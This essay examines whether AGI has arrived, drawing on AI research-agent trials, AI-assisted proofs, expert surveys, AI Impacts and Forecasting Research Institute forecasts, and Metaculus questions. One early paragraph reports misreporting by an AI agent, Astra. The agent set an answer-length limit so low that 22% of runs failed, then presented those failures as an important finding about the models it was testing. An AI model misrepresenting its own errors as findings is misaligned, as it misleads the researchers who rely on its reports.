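In mathematics, an agent can try thousands of bad ideas at little risk, because the proof checker Lean will reject any argument that doesn't work. Much research has no equivalent check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar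 outcome.

Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate. The original authors may also be harsh judges, since they had already decided how to answer these questions themselves. But the study suggests that research takes more than the ability to run the experiments.

In a pilot experiment during Epoch's test, Astra set the limit on the length of the tested models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, but Hong and colleagues point out that Astra's own setup caused them. The program had run as written, so no automatic check of the code would have caught the mistake, and somebody had to find the result suspicious and ask where it came from.

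Astra is newer than the models Kirgis and colleagues tested, so the weakness still existed in the autumn of 2026. It may be easier to fix than it looks, for instance by having a second agent examine every surprising result. But that agent would need good judgement too, which can be hard to achieve. The AI judge accepted nearly three times as many freelance projects as people did.

### Whose achievements are they?

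Systems built on the same technology have apparently proved the Riemann hypothesis and failed to design an acceptable engagement ring, but no single system did all of the work above.

| Result | System | What people contributed | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes solution | Unreleased OpenAI model; Astra wrote the Lean version | Choice of problem, prompts, passing ideas between groups | Lean, though the written paper doesn't match |
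| Riemann hypothesis | Claude, version not stated | Alpöge's approach and guidance | Lean and several independent checkers |
| 15.8% of freelance projects | Claude Fable 5 with a critic agent | Briefs and files | Human judges |
| 65% of requirements on Epoch's tasks | Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, separately | Tasks and examples | Epoch's standards for its staff |
| Two AI research projects, both rejected | Claude Opus 4.8 | Research questions | The original authors |

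International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge's announcement did not identify the version of Claude, which could be publicly available or restricted to Anthropic's staff. OpenAI's mathematical model may be much better than Astra at ordinary office work, but the company has published no results for it on such work. Combining the best result from each row therefore describes a system that nobody has shown to exist.

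Part of the contrast would probably remain even if the same model had done all the work. Proofs and programs that a computer can check are good material for reinforcement learning, and a system can discard its failed attempts before anyone sees them. Neither advantage applies to designing a ring, because a computer can't check whether the client will like it. If this explanation is right, AI should keep improving fastest at tasks that are easy to check, and more slowly at ordinary work, as developers find ways to check it. The Remote Labor Index fits this reasonably well, since its scores are low but rising quickly.

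Supporters of the arrival claim could reply that human geniuses are uneven too. Many great mathematicians couldn't design a ring or edit a video, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The comparison is fair for a single skill, but a mathematician could learn jewellery design and remember it, which a released model can't easily do. Great mathematicians can also usually notice obvious errors, such as a video that is eight seconds long when the client wanted eight minutes.

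The mathematical results count for little under most definitions of AGI based on ability. Hendrycks and colleagues had already given GPT-5 full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't raise its successors' scores. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, "competent" AGI requires ordinary performance at most kinds of task, and such a proof shows extraordinary performance at only one.

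The results matter more for the claim that pre-training, post-training and reasoning are enough. A language model helped to settle a question that had been open for 167 years, and critics who said such models could only recombine what people had already written now have to explain how. But neither company has said whether its mathematical model depended on a new kind of training, so McGrew can't yet count these proofs as successes for the methods on his list.

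## What expert surveys and forecasts show

Most AI researchers work at neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, so they have had to judge those companies' methods from what the companies publish. People who doubt that pre-training, post-training and reasoning are enough for AGI often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

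### Whether current methods are enough

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% the questions on AI with a physical body, so the 76% is probably a share of far fewer than 475 people. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports it as a share of all 475 and says the question was about scaling up large language models. AAAI asked about all current approaches, so the respondents were more pessimistic than the article suggests.

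But McGrew's claim allows for refinement as well as scaling, so the AAAI respondents were not quite rejecting it. Someone who expects AGI to come from better architectures and much longer context could agree with McGrew and still tell AAAI that scaling alone is unlikely to work.

Their answers about reasoning help to explain the pessimism. Nearly 62% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning that they apply explicit rules, as a logic program does. It isn't clear what "half" would mean in practice. For example, OpenAI's language model found the argument for its Navier–Stokes proof, but Lean, a symbolic program, did the essential work of checking it.

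AAAI's panel worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so its respondents had seen at most the first reasoning models. A differently worded survey from about the same time sounds far more optimistic. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51% of AI researchers agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, and 24% disagreed. The two results are compatible because "AI research" includes methods that nobody has invented yet.

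The closest newer equivalent to AAAI's question comes from the publication Cybernews, which surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the release of Astra. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough and 26.2% said they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence needs a breakthrough.

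The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the drop from 76% to 52% in a year and a half doesn't necessarily mean that doubt fell. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten points either way. The later survey does show that experts were still divided after Astra, and that few were sure current methods would be enough.

Two-thirds of the respondents thought that AGI already existed or would within five years, and 52.4% thought it needed a breakthrough, so at least 18% must have believed both. Like Tworek, who expects AGI by 2029, they presumably expect someone to find the missing idea soon. Also, 23 people said AGI already existed, but only 20 said current methods were enough, so at least three of those 23 did not say current methods were enough. That makes sense only if they think an existing system contains an unpublished breakthrough,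 or if they didn't compare their answers.

### Dates from researchers and forecasters

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It asks when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median answers:

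| Survey | Median year | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Each survey gave an earlier date than the last. Forecasters who used everything they knew would already have allowed for the progress they expected, so they would be about as likely to move their dates later as earlier. Three moves in the same direction suggest that progress was repeatedly faster than researchers expected, or that they were slow to change their minds. Different people also answered each time, which could explain some of the movement.

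AI Impacts collected the answers behind the 2042 figure in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate GPT-5 and every model released in 2026.

When AI Impacts asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. That change of wording moved the date much further than eight years of progress had. The gap is very hard to make sense of, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything an accountant or a nurse does. AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of a list of separate problems, while "every occupation" makes them think of hospitals, courts and schools with nobody working in them. Whatever the reason, many researchers don't seem to have a settled date in mind.

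The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, used a more detailed definition when it questioned its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

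- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by how people performed in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This settles several questions that OpenAI's charter leaves open, such as how good the human competitor is and how much the machine may cost. It also excludes unreleased systems, such as the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

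The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. Since 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, we have to multiply by 0.8 to get the overall probability:

P(by 2050) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

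The same calculation gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

AI Impacts' definition, as written, is harder to meet. It includes physical work, allows no exceptions and requires the machine to be cheaper than a person, yet the predicted date is eight years earlier, so the definitions can't explain the difference. The institute's method may explain part of it. Its panelists had to predict when most of them would agree that AGI exists, and people may take years to agree about a system that is already in use.

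Forecasts also depend on who answers. Around the time of AI Impacts' latest survey, another group registered predictions for 2025. Epoch AI reports that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, under nearly the same definition as the survey used. Most had worked in or studied AI, but generally for five years or less, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Such views are common among people who work on AI safety, and the respondents had chosen to take part in a forecasting exercise about AI.

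AI Impacts' sample probably leans towards later dates. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses. The frontier laboratories now publish less at these venues, so their staff, who may expect faster progress, are probably under-represented. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier laboratories. But selection could also make the survey's dates too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

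### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, each with a checklist that a single system must fully satisfy. By late July 2026, about 1,800 people had made forecasts on one and 1,900 on the other.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges trying to expose it |
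| Knowledge and exams | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from pictures of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Average 90% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Language or code | Score 90% on sentences where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot body |
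| Median date in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Both questions have "general AI" in their titles, but their dates are four years apart because their criteria differ. Neither requires a system to do a job. The "first general AI system" question requires it to assemble a model car, so a system that could replace every accountant and lawyer wouldn't qualify if it couldn't also do that.

Both questions were still open in July, so Metaculus had not accepted that any system met either list of requirements. Leading models have averaged more than 90% on MMLU since late 2024, but the requirement is 75% in every subject, which is stricter. Two of the easier-looking requirements for weakly general AI are open to dispute. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, so forecasters have to guess what its judges would have accepted. The limit on SAT papers is a bigger problem, because training data drawn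 from much of the internet very probably includes more than ten of them. A modern model could therefore answer every question correctly and still not meet the requirement. Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests that the *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement is achievable, but somebody would have to run that test under the stated conditions.

The 2028 date may therefore depend partly on when somebody tests a suitable system and how strictly Metaculus applies its rules. But the criteria are public, so readers who think the model car is irrelevant can ignore that question.

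### Asking researchers whether AGI exists

In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of respondents said AGI already existed. The survey defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was originally trained for. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

Even in October 2026, when given a definition, more than three-quarters of these researchers did not say that AGI had arrived. That is useful evidence that more than a few stubborn critics disagree with Brockman and Jensen Huang. But "a wide range" could mean half of all intellectual tasks or nearly all of them, so two people with identical beliefs about Astra could answer differently.

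A larger survey wouldn't show whether researchers disagree about what Astra can do or only about how to read the definition. Suppose 30% of researchers read the definition loosely and say yes, and 70% read it strictly and say no. A survey of 100,000 people would measure that split precisely, even though they might all agree about what Astra can do. Cybernews could have learned more by asking whether Astra could do a particular job for a month without help.

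The Forecasting Research Institute's detailed definition leaves less room for this, but it also relies on a majority of the panel to decide whether a system qualifies. If every panelist waited for the others to be convinced, the date could move later even if they all agreed about the system.

### How well forecasters have done

Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The tournament asked 172 questions, so a few surprises were likely, but later forecasts have also been too low.

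Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert in the institute's newer panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance were the same each year for 15 years, it would be about 6% a year. By November 2026, AI had helped produce Lean-checked solutions to two of these problems. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but it happened very early in the forecast period.

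The spring 2026 survey had a similar problem before it closed. The institute asked experts to forecast METR's end-of-year record for the longest software task a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

The same experts did not expect eight-hour tasks until 2030. The increases from 1.5 hours to 3.4 and from 3.4 to eight are each slightly more than one doubling, but the median answers allowed about eight months for the first and at least three years for the second. The measured trend showed no sign of such a sharp slowdown, though one may still happen. Superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown.

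The younger forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. That is a reason to trust their dates somewhat more, but predicting next year's test scores is a different skill from predicting when a machine will outperform people at everything. Both groups could read the same benchmark trend correctly and still disagree about how much of a job the benchmarks leave out. Someone who underestimated every score could still be right to expect high-level machine intelligence around 2050, if skills such as learning on the job prove much harder for AI than mathematics.

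80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed the views of five groups of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. It concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion. McGrew's and Karpathy's dates, around 2030 to 2035, are also well within that range. The median also hides a lot of uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

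### Legg and Chollet change their forecasts

People who have kept the same definition for years avoid some of these problems, because a change in their forecast is unlikely to reflect a change in what they mean by AGI. Shane Legg, who suggested the term, had long given a 50% chance of reaching AGI by 2028, and in November 2026 he raised this to 65%. His definition requires a machine to do the kinds of mental work that people can typically do, a far lower standard than beating the 90th percentile in every office occupation.

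The change is modest. His odds rose from even to about 1.9 to 1, so he treated the new evidence as a little less than twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2028 as if it isn't. He still left a 35% chance that it won't arrive by then, so he was not claiming that Astra, or anything else available in November, already qualified as AGI.

Chollet moved his forecast for AGI earlier after Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. He has long doubted that high scores show intelligence, so he had more reason than most to explain the results away. His change of mind is good evidence that they surprised someone who understood the test. But expecting AGI sooner doesn't imply that Astra already qualifies.
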